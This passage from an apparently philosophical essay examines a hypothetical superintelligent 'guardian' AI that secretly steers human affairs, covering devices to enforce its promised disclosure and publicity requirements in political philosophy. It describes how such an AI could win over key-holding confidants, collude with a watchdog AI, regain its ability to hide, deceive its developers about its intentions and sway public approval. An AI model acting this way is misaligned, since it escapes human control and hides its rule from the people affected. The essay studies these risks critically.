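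Readers in year 50 would also need a reason to believe the message. The team could include detailed designs for machines that nobody in year 0 knew how to build. If engineers had invented some of these machines by year 50, and people held copies of the locked file dated before those inventions, the message would be hard to dismiss as a hoax.

### Confidants who hold proof

Where the exact date matters, Rivest and colleagues prefer trusted agents to puzzles. The user splits the key into shares, gives one to each agent, and sets how many shares are needed to rebuild it. The message can then be recovered even if some agents die, and it stays secret even if a few are corrupt.

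Suppose the guardian gives shares to 12 confidants who act independently. Each has a 50% chance of being alive and willing to act in year 50, and a 10% chance of releasing their share too early.

| Shares needed | Chance that enough confidants act in year 50 | Chance of early release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 72% |
| 3 | 98% | 11% |
| 4 | 93% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 81% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 19% | close to 0% |

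A threshold of four or five looks reasonable on these numbers. The guardian would give up its control over the evidence, and the confidants would have something much stronger than their own word.

The confidants are unlikely to act independently, because they all deal with the same guardian. If it persuades one of them in year 48 that disclosure would be a disaster, the same argument will probably work on the others. The guardian doesn't have to lie or threaten anyone, because people who have kept a secret for decades, and have seen what the guardian does with it, may come to prefer secrecy on their own. The confidants can check on one another, but they can't easily tell whether they reached a shared opinion honestly.

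Rivest and colleagues' own version of the scheme avoids much of this problem. Their agents each publish a new secret number at regular intervals, say every hour, and don't store anyone's messages. A user can have a share of a key encrypted with the number that an agent will publish on a certain date, and the agent never learns what the message is about. Rivest and colleagues think small tamper-proof devices could serve as the agents.

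If the team used a service like this, the agents wouldn't know that the guardian existed, so it couldn't win them over without revealing itself. Thousands of other people might rely on the same numbers for wills, auctions and diaries, and they would notice if the service stopped. The agents would still have to keep publishing for 50 years, and someone would have to combine the shares and announce the message. A few confidants could do that, or the message could be addressed to archives and newspapers that had agreed to open a time capsule.

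### A second AI with one job

The team could also launch a second AI whose task is to reveal the guardian in year 50 if it hasn't revealed itself. The guardian would have to let this second AI learn its secrets and grow strong enough to resist it, so the guardian would no longer be the only great power in the world.

The second AI wouldn't need to be stronger than the guardian, because it would only have to get the evidence to the public once, while the guardian would have to stop it every time. If it had a 5% chance of succeeding in each of five years, and the attempts were independent, its overall chance would be about 23%, just above the 20% minimum given earlier. A guardian that learned from each attempt would reduce that chance.

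The two systems might also collude, even if both mean well, simply by agreeing with each other. If the second one is a copy of the guardian, or shares its view that people are happier not knowing, it will reach the same conclusion in year 50 for the same reasons. The team would do better to build the second system differently and give it no opinion about whether disclosure is good for people.

A simple system can't be talked out of publishing, but the simpler it is, the less able it is to protect itself from a superintelligence for 50 years. A system capable enough to protect itself might become a second hidden superintelligence for the team to worry about. It could develop its own reasons to delay, or threaten to reveal the guardian early to get its way.

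They could examine both systems before the launch, and each system could check on the other afterwards. But if the two agreed to stay silent, nobody else would find out. Regular reports from the second AI to human confidants would help only if the confidants could tell whether the reports were true.

### Losing the ability to hide

Finally, the guardian could arrange to lose its ability to stay hidden, which would be a foreclosure guarantee. It might use only equipment that begins to identify itself openly in year 50, or hide using irreplaceable parts that wear out by then. It would keep most of its other powers, so it could go on preventing wars after it was revealed.

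Patell and Guest discuss a similar idea, active shields, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. These weapons would reassure rivals only if nobody could remove that restriction and if they made up enough of the state's arsenal. Likewise, if only half the guardian's machines identified themselves, the guardian could retire those and act through the others.

The guardian might also regain the ability to hide by inventing a new way to do it. This ability seems especially hard to give up on its own, since it depends more on intelligence and planning than on any particular machine. To lose it permanently, the guardian might have to become less intelligent overall, which would make it worse at protecting people.

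A gradual loss of the guardian's cover would be easier to check than a sudden change in year 50. If the cover began to weaken in year 45, people would notice odd events, and some would investigate. The guardian would then have a good reason to speak first, like a parent who knows that their child will soon take a DNA test. But people might also discover it too early and in a confused way, and finding out that it exists would not give them its record.

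None of these devices is likely to be very reliable against a guardian that has changed its mind, but the team could use several. Patell and Guest likewise recommend combining measures that wouldn't be enough on their own. Three devices that each had a 10% chance of exposing the guardian would have a 27% chance together, if they failed independently. The devices should differ as much as possible, because three puzzles that depend on the same prediction about computers would all fail if that prediction were wrong.

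The more reliable the devices are, the more it matters whether anyone can stop them in a real emergency. If year 50 arrives during a nuclear standoff, a sealed file will still open on schedule. Patell and Guest are unsure whether automatic penalties should have an override, because a dominant state might use one to escape punishment, but a system without one could cause a disaster by mistake. The team could let the confidants, instead of the guardian, delay the release, and keep the earlier limit of three one-year delays. Several confidants would have to agree to each delay, and if they did nothing, the evidence would come out.

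## Whether an unenforceable promise of disclosure meets a publicity requirement

Even if the devices work and people learn the whole truth in year 50, the guardian will have run their affairs for half a century without telling them. Many philosophers hold that power is legitimate only if it meets a publicity requirement, meaning that people know about it, or at least that it could survive their knowing. They disagree about what people must know and when, and the promise matters far more under some versions of the requirement than others. They were also writing about governments, so applying each principle to a guardian takes an extra step in the argument.

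### Kant's test

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed a publicity test for actions that affect other people's rights. In the translation given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), such actions are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity", where a maxim is the principle on which someone acts. One applies the test by imagining that the maxim is announced, so no actual announcement is needed. An action that passes may still be wrong for some other reason.

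One of Kant's examples is a large state that wants to absorb a small one lying across its territory. If the large state announced this maxim, small states would unite against it or other powers would compete to take the small one, and the plan would fail. Kant takes that as a sign that the plan is unjust.

The guardian seems to fail in the same way, because announcing "I am secretly steering human affairs" would end the secrecy. But a police force that announced the date of a raid on the local mafia would also ruin its plan, and the raid isn't unjust. The police can avoid this problem by stating their maxim more generally. They can announce that they never publish the dates of raids, and still catch people. David Luban (1996), whom the encyclopedia cites, observed that the more specifically a maxim is stated, the more likely publicity is to defeat it. Kant doesn't say how specific a maxim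 should be.

The guardian has the same choice of wording:

| Maxim | Would announcing it defeat it? |
|---|---|
| "I, the guardian launched last March, steer human affairs in secret" | Yes |
| "A guardian may steer human affairs in secret for 50 years and must then disclose" | Probably not, if nobody can tell whether a guardian exists |
| "A guardian may steer human affairs in secret for as long as it judges best" | Probably not, for the same reason |
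| "Use whatever means do people the most good" | No |

So a guardian can pass by choosing a vague enough maxim, whether or not it has promised anything.

Luban also suggested making the test less arbitrary by treating a plan's defeat by publicity as a sign of injustice only if the reaction that defeats it has some moral justification. Small states that unite against an invader have one because they are defending themselves, but mafiosi who flee a raid do not. If people learned of the guardian, some would panic and others would try to evade it, and neither reaction counts for much against it. But many would object for a respectable reason, which is that they think they are entitled to know who runs their affairs. On Luban's reading, the guardian's secrecy therefore looks at least partly unjust. A promise to tell people in 50 years might soften their objection but wouldn't remove it.

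Kant's own remarks about power cause more trouble. He says that a ruler can openly announce that rebels will be put to death, because a ruler with "irresistible power" need not fear that the announcement will frustrate his purpose. The encyclopedia points out that, by this reasoning, the stronger a despot is, the more of his maxims will pass the test. A guardian stronger than all governments combined could announce "I will steer human affairs whatever people think" and still do it. Its strength would not usually help a plan to stay hidden pass the test, since announcing the plan would end the secrecy. But a guardian that could erase memories, as Prometheus does, could pass even with that plan by announcing it and then making everyone forget, which is worse than the hiding the test was supposed to catch.

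The encyclopedia avoids this problem by stressing that Kant has an ideal, rational public in mind, though his examples don't fit this reading well. The test would then be whether such a public could accept the guardian's maxim, and the guardian's power to impose it would be irrelevant.

### What the guardian's maxim really is

The promise seems to help if the judge is a rational public. Such a public might accept "conceal for 50 years, then disclose", because the secrecy has a fixed term and ends with an account. It has much less reason to accept "conceal while I judge it best", which lets the guardian alone decide how long to go without giving an account. The obvious objection is that a guardian free to postpone disclosure is really acting on the second maxim, whatever it tells the team.

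This objection is mistaken because what the guardian could do doesn't show what it would do. Someone who borrows money from a friend without witnesses could keep it and deny the debt, but it doesn't follow that her maxim is "repay if it suits me". To find out her maxim, we need to know what she would do if keeping the money suited her.

The same question shows which maxim the guardian is acting on. Suppose that in year 50 hiding looks 10 points better than disclosure, as in the launch game. A guardian that would disclose anyway is acting on the fixed-term maxim, while one that would hide is acting on the open-ended maxim, even if in year 0 it sincerely expects disclosure to turn out best. If disclosure turns out best, the guardian that would have hidden will reveal itself on time, but it will have acted for 50 years on a maxim that a rational public would probably reject.

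A guardian of this second kind also used the promise to get itself launched. Its full maxim is something like "promise disclosure in year 50, then hide for as long as I judge best". If the team had known this, they would probably have refused to launch it, so publicity would have defeated the plan. Their reason would have been an objection to permanent secret rule, which is the sort of morally justifiable ground that Luban had in mind. A guardian that never promised anything would not have this fault. So under Kant's test, a promise improves the position of a guardian that will keep it against its own inclination and worsens the position of one that won't.

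The two guardians behave identically for 50 years. The team could use what they know of the guardian's design to guess which one they have built, but the public has no basis for guessing.

### Actual publicity

A stricter requirement is that people must actually know. John Rawls built this into his account of a just society in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In what he calls a well-ordered society, everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others do too. The main institutions satisfy those principles, and people generally know that they do.

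This leaves room for secrets, since citizens can know and accept the rules under which their state spies on its enemies without knowing the names of the spies. But the guardian is an institution, and more powerful than any other. Even with the promise, people won't know it exists before year 50, so they can't know whether it satisfies their principles. Until then, they will also be wrong about the institutions they do know, because they will credit their parliaments and diplomats with decisions that the guardian shaped.

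Arguments about voting show how hard it would be for the guardian to justify its secrecy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill thought people should vote openly, "under the eye and criticism of the public", because a vote affects others, and he thought voters were answerable even to people who had no vote. Jeremy Bentham favoured secret ballots where publicity would expose voters to pressure from private interests, and Mill agreed that secrecy could be the smaller evil where a powerful few could coerce voters. Both men therefore defended secrecy to protect the weak from the strong. Nobody can coerce the guardian, and it has far more power over other people than any voter, so their reasoning favours openness in its case.

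*The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) argues that the right to know has inherent limits. People disagree about which information they need to make their own choices or to hold officials to account, so somebody has to decide what the right covers. When a legislature decides this, it also decides what the state may keep secret. A guardian could use this argument only if a legislature had permitted its secrecy, but in the running case the guardian decides for itself what to keep secret.

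*Why states have no right to privacy* (Mokrosinska, 2018) considers two other defences of official secrecy. The first is that governments have a right to privacy, as individuals and private clubs do. Mokrosinska rejects this because a government's conduct is its citizens' business and therefore not private. She accepts the second, that a democratic state's authority to make decisions includes a right to keep some of them secret. Neither defence helps the guardian, because its existence isn't a private matter while it runs other people's affairs, and it has no democratic authority that could give it a right to secrecy.

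### Second-order publicity

Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson (1996) proposed a publicity requirement that a government can meet while keeping secrets. As Mokrosinska explains, they think the public need not know the secrets, as long as people can debate whether the secrecy is necessary and what form it should take. Thompson (1999) called this second-order publicity about first-order secrecy. For example, Americans don't know what is in a classified file, but they can read the executive order governing when officials may classify one and campaign to change it.

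Other supporters of this approach have added safeguards or broadened the case for it. Stirnimann, in *The Publicity Principle and State Secrecy*, wants every decision to conceal something to be reviewed by at least one person outside the body concealing it. Bruno (2017), in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, argues that representation, liberty and equality can justify secrecy in some settings, such as deliberation, and openness in others.

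The guardian's promise to the team doesn't provide second-order publicity. The team know that the guardian is hiding and when it is supposed to stop, but they are not the public. They also aren't outside reviewers in Stirnimann's sense, because they built the guardian and chose to launch it in secret.

In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) explains why a guardian can't easily fix this. He develops the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele's distinction between shallow and deep secrets. If an employee knows that her boss held a meeting about her work but not what anyone said, the discussion is a shallow secret, and she can ask about it or complain. If she doesn't know about the meeting at all, the discussion is a deep secret, and she can't do either.

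Pozen treats a secret's depth as a matter of degree and measures it by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out. By these measures, the guardian is nearly as deep as a secret can be. Perhaps a dozen people know about it, all of whom worked on the same project and had similar reasons to want it to succeed. Everyone else knows nothing about it and will find out only after 50 years of decisions have taken effect.

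The public can't debate a policy of hiding the guardian without knowing that the policy exists, and that knowledge would make the secret much shallower. So a guardian can't both stay a deep secret and have second-order publicity, for the same reason that the public can't receive its promise. The only apparent way around this is for the public to approve the policy before the concealment begins.

### What the public could approve in advance

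Suppose people vote for a law that lets a guardian hide for 50 years, and nobody tells them afterwards whether the project went ahead. Their position would resemble that of someone who asks a US agency for a document and gets a Glomar response, in which the agency refuses to confirm or deny that the document exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a published principle could allow such responses, provided that the public has debated the legitimate grounds for secrecy and there are procedural checks. The guardian's law could meet the first condition. The second is harder to meet, because people would have to check something more powerful than themselves.

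The ballot would also have to specify what people were approving. Pozen discusses the US government's radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War. Americans knew that their government was at war and would keep military secrets, but this gave them no real warning that it might be running such experiments. Similarly, voters who approved "confidential assistance from an advanced AI" would have had no warning that the AI might hold back medical research to protect its cover. A ballot that described the likely interventions honestly would be more informative, but voters might then reject the proposal.

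Even then, Pozen doubts that a vote is enough. He accepts that people can decide now to give up some openness later, and judge the results after that. But the keepers of a deep secret can pursue policies that others can't learn about, check or influence. He describes a decision to permit this as abandoning self-rule rather than delegating a task. A sunset that the guardian can't escape would answer part of his objection, since people would eventually judge the results, though they would first spend 50 years without any check. If the guardian can escape the sunset, it can also prevent them from ever judging the results.

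The guardian might say that it didn't need to ask, because people would have agreed. Pozen allows ordinary officials to rely on this kind of argument in some cases, but says keepers of deep secrets have little basis for it, because they can't test public opinion without making the secret shallower. A superintelligence might not need to test it, since it could perhaps predict a referendum more accurately than any poll. But Muñoz's point about borrowing a neighbour's bicycle still applies, because knowing that she would agree is different from having asked her. If the team were confident of a favourable vote in year 0, they would also have had less reason to avoid holding one.

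### Deferred publicity

The promise helps most under a publicity requirement that lets the account come later. Governments already disclose late when they declassify old files, and Pozen accepts that delay can be the best option in practice if early disclosure would undermine the policy. By promising, a guardian at least commits itself to giving an account, and it meets the requirement in year 50 if it keeps its word.

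But it is unclear whether the guardian meets the requirement in year 20. One could say that it does if it will disclose on time. The legitimacy of its rule in year 20 would then depend on what it does 30 years later, which nobody living under it can find out. Alternatively, one could say that people need some assurance that the account is coming, which an unenforceable promise known only to the team does not give them.

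The second reading seems better, because accountability is partly meant to affect how people use power while they have it. An official who knows that an inquiry will examine a decision in five years has a reason to be careful today. A guardian that can call off its own inquiry has this reason only as far as it already intends to let the inquiry happen.

The length of the delay matters too. On Pozen's account, disclosure reduces a secret's depth most when others can still influence the decision. He would count a CIA plot to kill a foreign leader as a deep secret even if the public learned of it immediately after the killing. By that standard, a full confession in year 50 would let people judge how the guardian had used its power, but it would not make the secret kept until then any less deep.

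A confession might not be very useful by itself. Bruno argues that mandatory disclosure is rarely enough, and proposes adversarial practices that help people challenge unjustified secrecy. He also stresses that somebody has to interpret what officials disclose. Critics would need the time and freedom to dispute the guardian's record, and a guardian that kept all its powers would have to tolerate them.

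### People who die before the sunset

About 60 million people die every year. At that rate, some 3 billion would die during the 50 years of concealment without learning who had governed them. They would include everyone the guardian let die to protect its cover, who arguably have the strongest claim to an explanation.

Others could receive the account on behalf of the dead. Relatives could learn why the guardian failed to prevent a particular shipwreck, and they might be able to demand an apology or compensation. But the survivors as a group are a poor stand-in for the dead, because they benefited from the policy. If the guardian sacrificed a few people each year to keep a secret that helped everyone else, the people it helped would be judging whether the sacrifice was worth it.

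A shorter term would help, but even with a sunset of 10 years, about 600 million people would die before the disclosure. The guardian could also tell people the truth on their deathbeds, but they could hardly check it or discuss it, let alone act on it, and publicity is valuable because it lets people do these things.

Governments also keep secrets that outlast people. Many Americans who wanted to read the Kennedy files died before 2025. But they knew the files existed, and some campaigned for decades to have them released.

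### Comparing three arrangements

The table compares the running case with a guardian that has promised nothing and with a scheme that the public approved in advance and that includes mechanisms that make the sunset binding.

| Requirement | No promise | Unenforceable promise known to a few | Binding scheme approved by the public in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant's test | Depends on how generally one states the maxim | Better if the guardian would disclose against its own inclination, worse if it wouldn't | Passes more easily, since the public has already seen the maxim and accepted it |
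| Actual publicity | Not met | Not met before year 50, met afterwards if the guardian keeps its word | People know the rules from the start, but not what the guardian does until year 50 |
| Second-order publicity | Not met | Not met, because the public doesn't know that there is a policy to debate | Met on the day of the vote, though Pozen doubts that people can authorise so deep a secret |
| Deferred publicity | Not met unless the guardian happens to disclose | Met if the guardian keeps its word, but people have no assurance of this | Met for those who live long enough |

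Unlike the running case, the approved scheme has public approval, which gives people a say over the policy, and a binding sunset, which makes an account likely. Each has its effect even without the other. So a team that couldn't risk a vote could still improve its position under deferred publicity by binding the guardian to the date. Binding the guardian wouldn't help with second-order publicity, and the people who learned the truth in year 50 could still fairly complain that nobody had asked them.

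### Secrecy that needs no promise

Some philosophers reject publicity requirements altogether. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that an action can be right if done secretly and wrong if done openly. For example, if people generally came to believe that useful lies were acceptable, the common feeling against lying would fade and they would lie too much. A rare, useful lie may therefore be right as long as few people learn that it is right. By contrast, society can openly permit celibacy, even though it would be disastrous if everyone practised it, because most people will want to marry anyway.

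Sidgwick then applied this reasoning to his own view, concluding that if it is dangerous for people to believe that secrecy can make an action right, those who believe it should keep that belief fairly secret too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luban called this "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in "Secrecy in Consequentialism" (2010). They acknowledge that Kant and Rawls would disagree, but argue that anyone who judges actions by their consequences should accept that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do or recommend openly. If secrecy has better consequences, a consequentialist will find it hard to explain why publicity should matter more than the people it would harm.

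MacIntosh (2018), in *Logically Private Laws*, makes a related case for secret laws. He imagines an arrangement that offers everyone a better expected life than any alternative, but that some people would wreck through ignorance or weakness of will if they knew about it. He thinks secret laws should then protect it, for those people's sake as well as everyone else's. He denies that lawmakers always have to consult the public to learn what it wants. He says Canadian party leaders long had a little-known pact to keep the death penalty out of Parliament, because they thought a vote taken in anger after a horrible crime would not express what Canadians really wanted.

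A guardian could make an even stronger case for concealment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hidden guardian would save 200 million lives over 50 years, and an openly known one only 100 million because governments would fight to control it. Anyone who insists on publicity would then have to justify the 100 million extra deaths to the people who would die. The 3 billion who died without receiving an account of what the guardian did would at least have lived in a safer world. Concealment then looks much less like an insult to the public, and many people might choose it for their children.

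The usual practical reply is that secretive rulers make bad decisions. Pozen argues that the utilitarian case for deep secrecy depends on two doubtful assumptions: that those keeping the secret pursue their goals better without outside criticism, and that their goals are the right ones. The first is doubtful for officials, who are prone to groupthink and miss useful advice. It is more plausible for a superintelligence, which may have little to learn from its critics.

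The second assumption is no easier to defend for a guardian than for an official. Pozen gives the example of a public health agency that hides an outbreak to prevent panic. The agency may know more than anyone about the disease, but that doesn't make it an expert in weighing people's safety against their freedom to take their own precautions. The guardian may likewise be right that secrecy saves 100 million lives, but it would still have to decide how much it matters that people know who rules them, which better forecasts of death rates can't settle.

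For a defender of Sidgwick, the promise does little to justify the secrecy. If concealment has the best consequences, it is right without a promise, and if it doesn't, a promise to stop in 50 years can't make it right in the meantime. The promise matters only through its effects, such as persuading the team to launch. MacIntosh's defence of secret laws is more demanding in one respect. He expects elected representatives to oversee these laws and publicly approved institutions to authorise them, but the guardian in the running case has neither form of democratic support.

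### Whether a guardian that agrees with Sidgwick can be believed

Suppose the team suspects that the guardian accepts Sidgwick's view and asks it directly. A guardian that doesn't accept the view would say no. A guardian that does accept it would also say no if it thought that admitting this would prevent a beneficial launch, because the view implies that it should hide its acceptance in that case. If the team put the chance that the guardian accepts the view at 40% before asking, they should still put it at 40% after hearing no.

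Its promise to disclose is no more informative. Sidgwick says it may be right to teach one group openly what it would be wrong to teach another. A guardian could therefore tell the team it will reveal itself in year 50, plan something else, and think it had acted rightly. Even if it sincerely intended to disclose, as it might, its principles would give it no reason to refuse to deceive the team if deception looked better later.

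Sidgwick put one limit on lying. He thought that in a community of only enlightened utilitarians, nobody could justify a lie while admitting that it would be harmful for others in the same position to lie, because the liar would have no reason to expect the others to act differently. This limit does little to restrain a guardian, since nobody else is in its position. The philosopher Adrian Piper, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that secrecy might be useful even in such a community, because openly conditional promises would cause coordination problems much like those Hodgson described. A guardian would have the same reason to hide how it really treats promises.

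The doctrine also interferes with disclosure itself. In year 50 the team expects the guardian to explain why it acted. An honest answer would be that it believed secrecy made its rule right. Other developers and governments might find that convincing and start secret projects with less benevolent or less capable systems. By Sidgwick's reasoning, the guardian should then give a safer explanation. It could reveal its existence, record and powers on time and still mislead everyone about its reasons, which are the hardest part of the disclosure to check. If it couldn't think of a convincing substitute, it might postpone the whole disclosure, and the danger of encouraging imitators would remain the following year.

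A consequentialist guardian may still keep its promise. It may judge that disclosure is best, perhaps because it highly values people being able to trust AI systems afterwards. But the team would have to learn this from the guardian's design or rely on devices that the guardian can't undo.

### Approval after the fact

Suppose that the guardian discloses on time, historians examine its record and find that it prevented three wars, and most people say they are glad it existed. Their approval would not necessarily make the 50 years of secrecy legitimate.

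Owen's distinction between justification and vindication, which Mokrosinska uses on the Blog of the APA, shows why this doesn't follow. Authority is permission to act from now on, so it needs reasons available in advance. A lack of regret in year 50 could only vindicate the guardian's rule, and Owen holds that vindication doesn't justify an act retrospectively. The public could therefore be grateful for the guardian's rule and still believe that the guardian never had the right to rule. People sometimes feel this way about politicians who did something wrong to prevent a disaster.

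Vindication also suits single acts better than long policies. Mokrosinska draws on Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon, who argue that necessity can sometimes permit violating a basic moral principle, but only as a singular act that sets no rule for the future. Secretly stopping one nuclear launch could fit that description. Hiding for 50 years, on a schedule the guardian agreed in advance, is closer to a standing policy, which they say necessity can't support. If the guardian planned from the start to be vindicated, it was treating vindication as advance permission, which Owen says it isn't.

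Mokrosinska uses the same argument against Gutmann and Thompson, who think citizens can authorise secrecy by debating whether it is necessary. She replies that a debate can't turn necessity into a source of authority, because no rule can specify in advance what necessity will require. If she is right, the publicly approved scheme in the table is less justified than it looks, at least if its only justification is "we need a guardian to survive". A better justification would be the right to secrecy that she thinks a democratic state's authority can include. That would require the guardian to act under the state's authority and remain accountable, which is difficult to arrange for something stronger than the state.

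The public's verdict may also be unreliable in practice, because by year 50 the guardian will have influenced what people read, how rich they are and what they fear. Even without trying to, it may have produced a population that approves of guardians, and it would then be partly responsible for their lack of regret. To get a more trustworthy verdict, it could wait some years after disclosure, stop influencing public opinion during that time, and let people compare its claims with whatever evidence they can find.

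Mokrosinska describes several ways a political community might respond to officials who broke the rules in an emergency. Courts could exempt them from punishment, prosecutors could decline to bring charges, and the public could excuse or condemn them. These responses matter because the community could have punished the officials. People who condemned a guardian in year 50 would have no such power over it and would go on living under it unless it had also promised to step down.
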